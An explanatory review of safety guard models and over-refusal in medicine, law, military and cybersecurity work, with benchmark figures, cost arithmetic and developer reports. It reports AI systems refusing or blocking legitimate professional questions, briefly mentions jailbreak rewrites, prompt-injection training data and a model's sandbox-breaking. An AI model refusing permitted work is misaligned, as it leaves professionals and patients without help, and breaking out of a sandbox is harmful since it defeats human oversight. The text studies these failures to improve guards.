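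Choi and colleagues report only F1 scores. A firm therefore can't tell from them how often ExpGuard would stop a professional's legitimate work.

They also tested requests rewritten with jailbreak methods. Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard sometimes detected a larger number of specialised requests after the rewriting than before. These guards probably recognised the form of the attack but not the harm in the original request. ExpGuard was only slightly better than WildGuard on the rewritten specialised requests, but adding 270 examples of such attacks to its training data put it clearly ahead.

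### Why general guards did well on dangerous medical requests

A medical benchmark from June 2026 seems to contradict these results. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested guards on MedHarm, a set of 1,100 harmful medical requests, and measured false alarms on 1,000 questions from US medical licensing exams.

Llama Guard 3 1B blocked 98.6% of the harmful requests and 7.4% of the exam questions. For ShieldGemma 2B, the figures were 98.5% and 5.3%. OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46.0% of the harmful requests and 0.2% of the exam questions. (Some of the published numbers conflict. ShieldGemma's count of 1,044 blocked requests works out at 94.9%, and an appendix gives lower false-positive rates of 6.4% for Llama Guard and 1.3% for ShieldGemma.)

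By contrast, ShieldGemma 9B had an F1 of 38.5% on ExpGuard's medical requests, and Llama Guard 3 8B had 69.1%. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap.

Li and colleagues tested smaller model versions than Choi and colleagues did, and smaller versions would normally do worse. But version can't be the main reason for the difference in results, because ShieldGemma 2B caught none of the unsafe financial or legal requests in Poly-Guard. The strong medical result for Llama Guard 3 1B is another reason to doubt its chance-level scores in Poly-Guard.

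**Definitions of harm.** MedHarm has 110 requests in each of ten categories, including secret poisoning, lethal overdoses, chemical and biological weapons, and drugging people for sexual assault. General guards already screen for these serious crimes and threats to life. ExpGuard's categories also include unqualified professional advice and misinformation, and Poly-Guard covers breaches of professional rules.

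**Openness.** About 40% of MedHarm's requests have a professional pretext, such as a toxicology report, and others use role-play. But a pretext doesn't hide a request's purpose the way jargon can. Even some of the requests that Llama Guard missed state their aim plainly, such as drugging someone's drink so they pass out and remember nothing. By contrast, the enema request in ExpGuard's data looks harmful only to someone who knows what the solution is for.

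Poly-Guard's safe requests are near copies of its unsafe ones, but MedHarm's are exam questions, which look nothing like a request for an untraceable poison. A guard could therefore score well on MedHarm by flagging anything that connects drugs with death. Llama Guard's published mistakes are consistent with this approach. For example, it wrongly blocked a question about which drugs relieve breathing distress in dying patients.

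Differences in how the medical sets define harm and how openly dangerous their requests are probably explain most of the conflict. Running the same versions of each guard on both sets would show how much each difference matters. For now, a clinic can expect a good general guard to stop most openly dangerous requests, but has much less reason to expect it to recognise a dangerous procedure described in ordinary clinical language. MedHarm also does not test whether a guard catches factual errors in answers to innocent questions.

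### When a guard replaces a better refusal

Even when a request is dangerous, blocking it can make the system's response worse. Li and colleagues put each guard in front of several main models and had GPT-5-mini grade the results. One score was the share of unsafe answers. Another, safe helpfulness, rewarded responses that withheld harmful detail but gave useful medical guidance.

| Main model | Guard | Unsafe answers | Safe helpfulness |
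|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 1.6% | 96.2% |
| | Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| | OpenAI moderation | 1.6% | 50.8% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | None | 61.8% | 37.6% |
| | Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| | OpenAI moderation | 34.0% | 19.7% |

Llama 3.1 already refused nearly every dangerous request and usually explained why or suggested something safer. Llama Guard prevented only about 1.5 unsafe answers per 100 requests, but it replaced almost all of Llama 3.1's refusals with a stock message that offers no guidance. Someone who asks about a lethal overdose may be in danger, and directing them to help could matter more than refusing.

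OpenAI's moderation service made things worse when used with Llama 3.1. It blocked nearly half the requests, but the share of unsafe answers stayed at 1.6%. The main model would evidently have refused the blocked requests anyway.

The case for a guard is much stronger with OpenBioLLM, a medical model that answered most of the dangerous requests. Further medical training can make a model much less likely to refuse such requests. UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1, gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of them, compared with 1.6% for the original model. Another medical version did so for only 4.8%, so the effect depends on how developers train the model. A clinic should therefore measure how often its main model refuses dangerous requests before deciding how a guard should respond.

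The grading is more reliable for safety than for helpfulness. In a sample of 200, GPT-5-mini agreed with human reviewers on 91% of its judgements about unsafe content, but Li and colleagues don't report a similar comparison for the helpfulness scores. Still, a bare refusal contains no medical guidance, so the direction of the effect is clear.

The stock message, rather than the guard's verdict, makes the response less helpful. A system could instead pass a flagged request to the main model with an instruction to refuse and explain where to get help. Or it could keep a prepared message for each category, such as one with a crisis line for suicide and one with a poison centre for overdoses. A prepared message is safer if the main model often fails to refuse.

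### Giving the guard the rule

If a guard's list of harms leaves out a rule, the developer can supply the rule with each case. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes PolicyGuard-4B, a 4-billion-parameter guard trained to read a written rule and a list of the steps an agent took on a website, then decide whether the steps break the rule. A rule might ban buying alcohol or set a spending limit of $200. An agent can break the spending limit through several purchases that are each under it, so a guard that looks at one step at a time would miss the violation.

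Wen and colleagues checked whether this skill transfers by training the guard on four kinds of website and testing it on a fifth, leaving out each of the five in turn. Accuracy averaged 93.3% on the kinds in the training data and 90.8% on the kind left out. The lowest accuracy on a left-out kind was 90.2%, for maps.

These "domains" are simulated websites for shopping, shop administration, maps, discussion and software development, not professions. A typical rule forbids clicking "Delete" without confirming first, which takes no special training to apply. The result is good evidence that a small guard can apply an unfamiliar rule in an unfamiliar setting, but it doesn't show that the guard could apply a rule about haircuts, in the financial sense, if its training never covered the term.

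The labels also make the accuracy figures harder to interpret. An LLM labelled most of the cases by imitating human examples. When people relabelled 287 cases, they agreed with the original labels 89.8% of the time. The guard matches the labels about as often as people do, but some of its accuracy may come from learning the LLM's labelling patterns.

General safety guards did badly on this task. Violations make up 42.4% of the benchmark, so a guard that flags everything has an F1 of

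2 × 0.424 / (1 + 0.424) = 59.6%

Llama Guard 1, 3 and 4 all scored within 0.1 points of this, with accuracy of about 42%, so they must have flagged almost every case. Llama Guard 2 instead flagged almost nothing.

A general model can do much better if it is large enough. Google's Gemma 3 12B reached 89.6% accuracy without special training, compared with 90.1% for PolicyGuard-4B in the main test. The 4-billion-parameter model that PolicyGuard was built on reached only 69.0% before that training. Training therefore made a small model about as accurate as one three times its size, which matters most where memory is tight. PolicyGuard was also faster, taking 22.5 milliseconds per case on an Nvidia H100 server chip, compared with 51.3 for Gemma.

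In a test with a live agent, the guard checked actions before the agent carried them out. The share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule rose from 10.20% to 16.33%. These percentages fit 5 and 8 tasks out of 49, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

### Training a guard for one application

A bank may need a guard for a rule that no public dataset covers, and it may have few examples of customers breaking that rule. *Fence*, from JPMorgan Chase, describes a way to generate the missing examples with three LLMs:

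1. The **generator** receives harmless queries from real users and a description of the rule. It writes new queries that break the rule.
2. The **discriminator** receives a real query and an invented one. It picks out the invented query and explains what gave it away.
3. The **optimizer** uses these explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions, so that the next invented queries look more realistic.

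The cycle repeats until it reaches a set limit or further changes bring little improvement. The developers kept the discriminator's instructions fixed. When they let them change too, the discriminator drifted from judging whether queries were real to judging whether they were harmful. The design encourages this shortcut because every real query in the cycle is harmless and every invented one breaks the rule.

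The developers used the results to train a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters. For prompt injection, the training set had 500 real harmless queries and 500 invented attacks. For off-topic questions, it had 250 of each. They tested the guards only on real queries that people had labelled.

The results use macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe queries. A guard that never flags anything scores about 0.44 on both tests.

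| Guard | Prompt injection: macro F1 | Accuracy | Off-topic: macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained | 0.45 | 80% | 0.44 | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | 0.73 | 78% | 0.45 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained | 0.92 | 95% | 0.66 | 76% |

The result for prompt injection is convincing. The test had 581 queries, and the trained guard's accuracy was well above the 80% it would have scored by flagging nothing. The off-topic result is much weaker. Of the 200 queries, 154 were harmless, so flagging nothing would give 77% accuracy, slightly more than the trained guard achieved. The guard's higher macro F1 means that it caught some off-topic queries, but its false alarms on harmless ones lowered accuracy by slightly more than those catches raised it.

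The cycle itself seems to help. When the developers trained the same model on queries from a single round of generation, macro F1 was 0.86 for prompt injection and 0.45 for off-topic questions.

The comparison with GPT-5.2 is less informative about model size. GPT-5.2 had only instructions written by another LLM, while the small guard had trained on hundreds of queries from the application's own users. That training may explain much of the small guard's advantage.

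*Fence* also describes a guard on the main model's behaviour, which could stop a bank's chatbot from giving financial advice. Such advice is closer to professional harm than off-topic questions, but the paper reports no test of this guard. Generating examples for such a rule would be harder, because the LLM that writes them could miss the same jargon as the guard. A bank would need compliance staff to check the generated examples and to label real conversations for a test.

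## False alarms on legitimate professional work

Professionals often have to discuss harm in order to prevent it. A doctor asks what dose of a drug is lethal to stay well below it. A lawyer asks how a fraud worked, a soldier asks when the law permits an attack, and a network administrator asks how a piece of malware survives a restart. Dangerous requests use the same vocabulary, so a guardrail trained on general chat can easily confuse the two kinds of request.

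Blocking a legitimate request can put people at risk. A doctor who gets no answer may have to guess, and a security team may lose time while an attacker is inside its network. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) warns that a refusal in a conversation about mental health can worsen a person's distress and make it harder for them to get care.

### How many flags are correct

A guard's precision falls as harmful queries become rarer. If π is the share of queries that are harmful, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

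precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Li and colleagues reported false-positive rates on medical exam questions of 6.4% for Llama Guard 3 1B and 1.3% for ShieldGemma 2B. The table applies each rate to 100,000 hospital queries, assuming that 1 query in 1,000 is harmful and that the guard catches 98% of the harmful ones.

| | F = 6.4% | F = 1.3% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful queries flagged | 98 | 98 |
| Harmless queries flagged | 6,394 | 1,299 |
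| Share of flags that are correct | 1.5% | 7.0% |

At a false alarm rate of 6.4%, a reviewer would have to read about 66 flagged queries to find a harmful one, and a doctor who asks 50 questions a day would be blocked about three times a day. At 1.3%, the reviewer would have to read about 14, and the doctor would be blocked about twice every three days.

Better recall would hardly help. Even if the guard caught every harmful query, only 1.5% of its flags would be correct at the higher false-positive rate. For half of them to be correct, that rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. These figures assume that 1 in 1,000 queries is harmful, and harmful queries may be rarer than that in a hospital.

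### Choosing a threshold by cost

Low precision doesn't prove that a guard is too strict, because a miss may be much worse than a false alarm. The average cost per query is

cost = π(1 − R) × C_miss + (1 − π)F × C_alarm

where C_miss is the cost of one miss and C_alarm the cost of one false alarm.

Suppose a guard can use a strict threshold, with 98% recall and a 6.4% false-positive rate, or a lenient one, with 90% recall and a 1.3% false-positive rate. If 100 of 100,000 queries are harmful, the strict threshold catches 8 more of them but raises about 5,100 more false alarms. It is better only if a miss does at least 640 times as much harm as a false alarm.

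A missed request could easily do that much harm if the user wants help making a pathogen, but probably not if the user asks about a lethal dose that any pharmacology textbook gives. A single threshold for all kinds of harm will therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

A well-calibrated guard allows a simpler rule. If a query has probability p of being harmful, passing it costs p × C_miss on average and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

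p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

If missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the guard should block requests when its estimated probability of harm is above 1%. This rule fails if the guard is overconfident, because the actual probability may differ from its estimate.

A cascade makes false alarms less disruptive, because a flag at the first stage only makes a doctor wait briefly. That stage can therefore have a much lower threshold.

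### Apple's guardrails on the phone

Apple's Foundation Models framework lets developers build apps on the language model that runs on iPhones, iPads and Macs. The documentation for *SystemLanguageModel* describes the model's guardrails as controls that flag sensitive content in its input and output. When the guardrails flag something, the app receives an error called a guardrail violation instead of an answer.

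The error doesn't include a category of harm. In the forum thread *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, an Apple engineer explained that it means the prompt might contain "sensitive or unsafe content". The engineer advised removing sensitive words or, if the prompt is short, adding detail, but a developer may have to guess which word caused the problem.

Many of the reported false alarms involve ordinary content. Developers in the thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* reported that the guardrails blocked news articles that mention a death, questions about purifying water on a camping trip, and a journal entry about a violent crime against a friend. During testing of iOS 26, the guardrails blocked a question about the capital of France, while the same question about the fictional country Gondor got an answer. That fault was gone in the next test version.

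Apple's staff apologised in the thread and said they were working to reduce false positives. They asked users for examples and for their language and region settings, which affect the guardrails. For tasks such as summarising news, they recommended a permissive mode that turns the guardrails off, but warned that the model might still refuse.

The permissive mode works only when the output is plain text. Many apps use guided generation, in which the model fills in fixed fields such as a name and a date of birth. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer describes a snooker app whose users couldn't ask about the player Judd Trump, presumably because of his surname. The permissive mode fixed this when the app asked for a plain sentence, but the guardrails still blocked the request when it asked for a structured player card. A clinic's app that fills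 in patient records would face the same limit.

The most serious report concerns one sec, an app that interrupts people as they open social media and asks them to talk through their reasons. Many of its users struggle with their mental health, so the app asks the model whether the user seems to be in deep distress and, if so, shows crisis resources. According to the developer's post, *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, the guardrails often block this check, so the app gets no answer and shows no resources. The messages that most need a response are probably also the most likely to be blocked.

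The developer asked for more specific errors, and Apple replied that it was investigating the report. Until such errors exist, an app could treat a blocked distress check as possible distress and show the resources anyway, since an unnecessary banner would barely inconvenience the user.

A health app that summarised users' own glucose and menstrual data had a similar failure with a different cause. The app had worked since early 2026, but its developer reports in *Foundation Models* that every prompt failed after an update to the second test version of iOS 27. The prompts contained words such as "progesterone" and "diabetes", but the error was a refusal by the model, not a guardrail violation. The permissive mode made no difference, because loosening a guardrail can't fix a refusal that comes from the main model's training.

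Developers also have little control over when the behaviour changes. Apple updates the model with the operating system and lists three versions so far, for releases 26.0 to 26.3, 26.4 and 27.0. In *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*, one developer reported that the 26.4 model often refused even when the app asked only for a yes or no. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, another developer saw new guardrail violations around release 26.5. Apple lists no new model for that release, so the guardrails may change separately from the model. In its reply, Apple asked developers to report false positives.

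These posts show that failures happen, but not how often. Developers whose apps work have no reason to post, and nobody has published the number of requests behind the complaints. Azish explains in *Fixing guardrailViolation in Foundation Models* that the error can also occur when missing model files or wrong region settings make harmless prompts look unsafe. A clinic would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own prompts, and repeat the measurement after each update.

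### Lawful military questions

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, May 2026) measured how often main models refuse questions about military rules. Its benchmark has 519 multiple-choice questions in 12 categories, such as proportionality and the treatment of detainees. Three LLMs wrote the questions from US documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and people checked them.

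Only six of 21 models refused any questions. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused nine (1.7%), DeepSeek R1 seven, Llama 3 8B and Claude 4.5 Haiku six each, Claude 3.5 Haiku three, and a 17-billion-parameter version of Llama 4 two (0.4%). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused none.

Johns and colleagues publish these rates by model but not by category, though they describe some topics that triggered refusals. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused questions about weapons control status, the orders that determine when a unit may fire, perhaps because of words such as "engage". Qwen refused questions about neutrality. Johns and colleagues also report that DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories, which is inconsistent with its total of seven refusals.

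The low rates are weak evidence that models would rarely refuse soldiers. Johns and colleagues reviewed the questions to avoid violent content, and the models only had to choose a lettered answer. They did not test separate guards. Many of the models are old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and even the newest date from 2025.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 realistic queries that a model might consider unsafe for *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8% of them, the lowest rate among 31 public models. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite 98.2%. The veterans chose queries that models were likely to refuse, so these rates overstate how often a soldier would meet a refusal in a normal day's work. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military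 models and benefits if general ones look unsuitable.

The test counts blank replies separately from refusals and attributes them to guardrails, which partly separates the effects of guardrails from those of the main models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank for 12.8% of the queries and refused another 33.5%. Most other models returned no blanks. The main models' own refusals therefore caused most of the failures on this test, and an operator can't remove those as easily as a guardrail.

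Whether such a refusal is a false alarm depends on who is asking. A question about terrorist tactics may be legitimate from a soldier who has to defend a base, but a public chatbot can't tell who its user is. FitzGerald and colleagues want closed military models to refuse nothing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, takes the opposite view. She told The Intercept (2026) that "minimal refusal", a phrase from the debate over OpenAI's Pentagon contract, probably means "little or no safeguards". In ARMOR 2025, the models' average accuracy on the rules ranged from 81% to 95%. This supports keeping some check on the answers, because a model that never refuses can still give a soldier wrong advice about the law of war.

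### Security teams under attack

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about everyday work. It uses 2,390 legitimate prompts that students wrote while defending computer networks in a US college competition. Nobody chose the prompts to provoke refusals. Three models from 2024 refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing weaknesses that an attacker could use), 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for reading logs.

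The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But these percentages imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained such words, and that those prompts account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. A classifier given only the attack vocabulary and any claim of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance (AUROC 0.57), while one given a numerical representation of the whole prompt reached 0.83. Replacing a few alarming words would therefore prevent only a small share of the refusals.

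The models refused more often when a prompt said the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts with such a claim, for example that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claim from the same prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%. They also report a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both a claim and attack vocabulary, but judging by the published percentages, there were only about ten such prompts.

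### Medicine and biology

Main models can answer ordinary medical questions with almost no refusals. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models in nine languages, and overall refusal rates ranged from zero for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.44% for GPT-4o. All four answered every question in English. GPT-4o's highest refusal rate was 2%, in Zulu.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was an exception. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that it refused 17.4% of questions from US medical licensing exams, while two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4%. Of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, the other three models had all answered 215 correctly. On RareBench, which asks for likely diagnoses of rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases.

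Most of these refusals appear to come from a guard. Every refusal on RareBench came back with no text, as if something had stopped the request before the model began to answer. According to Constantin, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch because Fable 5 could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Okonkwo and colleagues had no access to the system's internals, so they couldn't confirm the cause.

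Rewording the request helped little. When they reran the 1,115 refused cases without the opening line about assisting a physician, Fable 5 refused 1,011 again. The rate was 99.7% for a collection of mostly inherited metabolic disorders in children and 48.8% for one whose answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. (Okonkwo and colleagues attribute these two rates to the original wording, but the counts match the second run.)

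In Anthropic's products, an older model was supposed to answer the blocked questions. A doctor is better off with a weaker answer than with none, so such a fallback makes a strict threshold easier to justify. But Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of a fallback in any of the 1,945 refusals they logged through the developer interface.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a change in August cut biology blocks by about 85% in use of Anthropic's products. It doesn't report the effect on exams, but the same cut would lower the refusal rate on the licensing exam from 17.4% to about 2.6%. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as in the previous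 model, but a drop in blocks can't show this without a measure of how many harmful requests get through.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, measured both kinds of error. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set ask for the same kind of protein design but name different targets. In one set, the targets are a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. Refusal rates across the 19 models they tested ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

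The study compared models using Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. A model scores zero if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting dangerous targets, so its extra caution mainly affected safer work.

J gives equal weight to recall and the false-positive rate. If 1 query in 1,000 is harmful, choosing the threshold with the highest J therefore treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be reasonable for toxins but is too strict for most medical questions. Even a guardrail with a high J may still wrongly flag a vaccine laboratory's work, because that work can legitimately involve the most dangerous targets.

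### Remedies and how people could abuse them

Adapting the guard to the field has the best evidence behind it. After training on legal questions, COGNIT-Guard's second-stage model raised far fewer false alarms and missed fewer violations. But this works only for the kinds of question in the training data, and iPhone app developers can't retrain Apple's guardrails.

Adjustable policies let a hospital permit questions about lethal doses while still blocking questions about weapons. Apple's permissive mode is less precise because it loosens the check for all sensitive content at once. A looser policy also applies to all of an app's users, so a setting that suits doctors may be unsafe for patients using the same app.

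Loosening a guard's rules whenever a user claims to be a professional is risky because anyone can type such a claim. Constantin reports that, according to Anthropic, bad actors disguise dangerous requests as ordinary research, and about 40% of the harmful requests in Li and colleagues' medical test had a professional pretext. The models that Campbell and colleagues tested seem to have been too strict, treating the claim as suspicious. A better guard would give the claim little weight either way and get the user's role from a source that an attacker can't simply write to, such as a hospital login.

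Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos, and Anthropic verifies them.

Verification can justify a looser guard if it lowers the share of queries that are harmful. Suppose only 1 in 100,000 queries from verified doctors is harmful, instead of 1 in 1,000. The strict threshold in the earlier example would then be worthwhile only if a miss did about 64,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. This argument fails if attackers can get verified or steal accounts, because harmful queries would then be concentrated among the users with the loosest checks. Some requests, such as for help making a pathogen more dangerous, could be harmful enough to block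 even for most verified users.

Verification also leaves out many legitimate users, such as students, small clinics and patients who want to understand their own results. They still face the ordinary guard, and may leave if it blocks them too often. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that directs requests to different models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). If users move to a model with weaker safeguards, the strict guard can no longer block any harmful requests they make.

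An app on a phone without a connection can't check a doctor's licence when the doctor asks a question. It could instead store a credential that the hospital issued earlier and that expires after a shift. A thief who unlocks the phone would then have the doctor's permissions for only a few hours.

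## Catching medical errors and recognising emergencies

A guard could block every openly dangerous request in a test like MedHarm and still fail a patient who asks an innocent question. The earlier patient with the tight chest, for example, asks whether to double a dose of blood pressure tablets. Suppose the assistant replies, "No, don't change your dose without speaking to your doctor." The input check finds no harmful intent in the question, and the output check finds no dangerous advice in the reply. But the reply doesn't mention that chest tightness can be a sign of a heart attack, or that the patient may need an ambulance.

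Every word of that reply is correct, so a guard can flag it only by comparing it with what a good answer would contain. This requires medical knowledge and often facts about the patient.

Four chatbots, including versions of Claude and Gemini, gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 ordinary patient questions in a study by Draelos and colleagues, cited in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026).

### How often advice could cause severe harm

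The most detailed evidence on omissions comes from questions asked by doctors rather than patients. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 100 cases in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. For each case, the benchmark lists actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

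Wu and colleagues tested 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any system's advice. A guard that blocks a flawed medical answer without replacing it could therefore leave the patient worse off, unless the patient gets help elsewhere.

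These rates probably overstate how often patients would come to harm. The grading often counted an action as missing if the model only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The rates also hold only if a doctor treats the advice as complete. The cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, so the rates may not apply to patients' everyday questions.

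Models that rarely give harmful advice can still leave out a lot. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harmful content and harmful omissions. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for content and 1.13 for omissions, and Claude Opus averaged 0.16 and 0.79. (Claude Opus also did the scoring, so its own results may be too favourable.)

One remedy is to have a second model review and revise the answer. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this reduced potential harm only when the final reviewer was a strong model. Teams of models from different companies did better than models from one company reviewing their own work, probably because they made different mistakes. A phone is unlikely to have room for a strong reviewer, so it would have to send the answer to a server.

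Asking a general model for a complete answer also helped, which doesn't require a second model. The same instruction made the clinical search tools worse, perhaps because they already had detailed instructions.

### Checking drug-safety reports against their source

Detecting errors is easier when a guard can compare the output with a source document. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) developed three guardrails for reports of drug side effects. Their model turned Japanese reports sent to the drug company GSK into English summaries for safety staff. Experts who reviewed 210 summaries found errors in drug names in 59% and in side effects in 66%.

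| Guardrail | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | Texts that don't resemble side-effect reports | False or incomplete reports in the usual format |
| Drug-name check | Drugs named in only one of the two texts | Wrong doses, wrong dates and some misspellings |
| Uncertainty check | Words that the model was unsure about | Errors that the model made with confidence |

The document check runs before the model translates anything. It averages the vectors for a text's tokens and measures how far that average is from the averages for stored reports. If the distance is large, the system can reject the text or send it to a person. Hakim and colleagues tested the check on 80 real reports and 25 other texts, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. The AUROC was 0.80, which is weak given that Wikipedia articles should be easy to tell from real reports.

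The drug-name check uses dictionaries to find every drug mentioned in the source and the summary, and treats a brand name and its generic name as the same drug. If a drug appears in only one of the texts, the system takes the report out of normal processing for correction. Hakim and colleagues call an invented drug name a "never event", a hospital term for an error that proper safeguards should always prevent. In 20 randomly chosen cases, the check caught every drug name the model had invented.

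Twenty cases are too few to show that such an error can never get through. The check also compares only names. If the source lists 5 mg of warfarin and the summary lists 50 mg, the names match and the error passes. An error also passes if the summary links a side effect to the wrong drug but mentions both drugs. A misspelled name can pass too, if the correct spelling appears elsewhere in the summary.

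Matching side effects worked less well because people often describe them in everyday words. Even the human translations contained many side effects that the check couldn't match, so it would raise many false alarms.

The uncertainty check highlights words for a person to review. Before writing each token, the model gives every possible token a probability p. The check calculates the entropy of these probabilities:

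H = −Σ p log p

H is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and high when many tokens are about equally likely. The display highlights the most uncertain 10%, 5% and 1% of tokens in increasingly strong shades.

Summaries that experts judged clinically accurate had higher uncertainty on average than inaccurate ones, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Hakim and colleagues still consider entropy a useful signal, but a reviewer who started with the most uncertain summaries would have tended to see the accurate ones first. The highlights might still point to errors within a summary, but the only evidence is one worked example.

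A drug-name check would suit a phone because looking up words in a dictionary takes very little computation. A clinic's assistant could use one to compare the drugs in its answer with the patient's medication list. But the check can't help when there is no list or document to compare with.

Research on drug safety has grown since then, but most of it is still at an early stage. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies, most of which used past data or benchmarks or tested a prototype. Models that looked for dangerous drug combinations often found most of the real ones but also raised many false alarms. The review concludes that the evidence supports using LLMs for specific tasks under supervision, not for making safety decisions alone.

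### A guard model with medical training

Without a source document, a guard has to rely on its own medical knowledge or search for evidence. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) presents a guard model for this case, in versions with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The model receives an answer, the available context (such as the question, the patient's history and any images) and the criteria to apply. It labels the answer safe or unsafe and gives a reason. The criteria cover medical safety, compliance with laws and professional rules, and ethics.

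In one example, an answer cites a US guideline to recommend a statin for a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL, but the guideline's recommendation excludes patients above 190. A statin may still be the right treatment, but that recommendation doesn't support it for this patient, and an ordinary guard model wouldn't flag the error.

The training has two stages. The developers first built a teacher model that gives verdicts, along with six specialist models:

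- one that applies medical rules
- one that checks calculations
- one that compares claims with the patient's text and images
- one that searches for evidence
- one that locates the risky passage
- one that reads values from reports and images

The final guard learned from examples these models wrote, and then from their feedback on its own output. Only this guard runs in deployment. The specialist that locates risks also learned to mark where a missing warning belongs, the kind of help the patient with the tight chest needed.

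The developers also trained the guard on pairs of answers that differ by a single error. These pairs make it harder for the guard to learn shortcuts, such as treating a confident tone as a sign of accuracy.

Across 11 test sets, the average F1 was 82.3% for the 4-billion-parameter version, 82.4% for the 9-billion version and 87.4% for the largest. A developer short of memory would lose only 0.1 points on average by choosing the smallest version over the middle one. But even at 4 bits per weight, the smallest version needs about 2 GB, which is too much for most phones that also have to run a main model. The smallest version scored 73.9% on two tests of false medical claims when it could search a knowledge base, which a phone would have to store or access over a network.

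The guard's smallest version has an F1 of 82.3%. If its precision and recall are about equal, it misses nearly one in five unsafe answers, and nearly one in five of its flags is wrong. The same team built the guard and the benchmark, although the benchmark draws on existing public tests.

The guard is meant to label an answer unsafe whenever it lacks the information to call it safe. Patients often leave out details, so this cautious rule could flag many good answers. A "safe" label covers only the criteria that the guard was given, so the reply about blood pressure tablets could pass a check for drug interactions without mentioning an ambulance.

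### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature within ChatGPT, on January 7, 2026, and researchers began testing its triage two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios, each written in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as laboratory results.

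They ran each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, for 960 responses in total. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had commented on the symptoms ("My friend said it's nothing serious") and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

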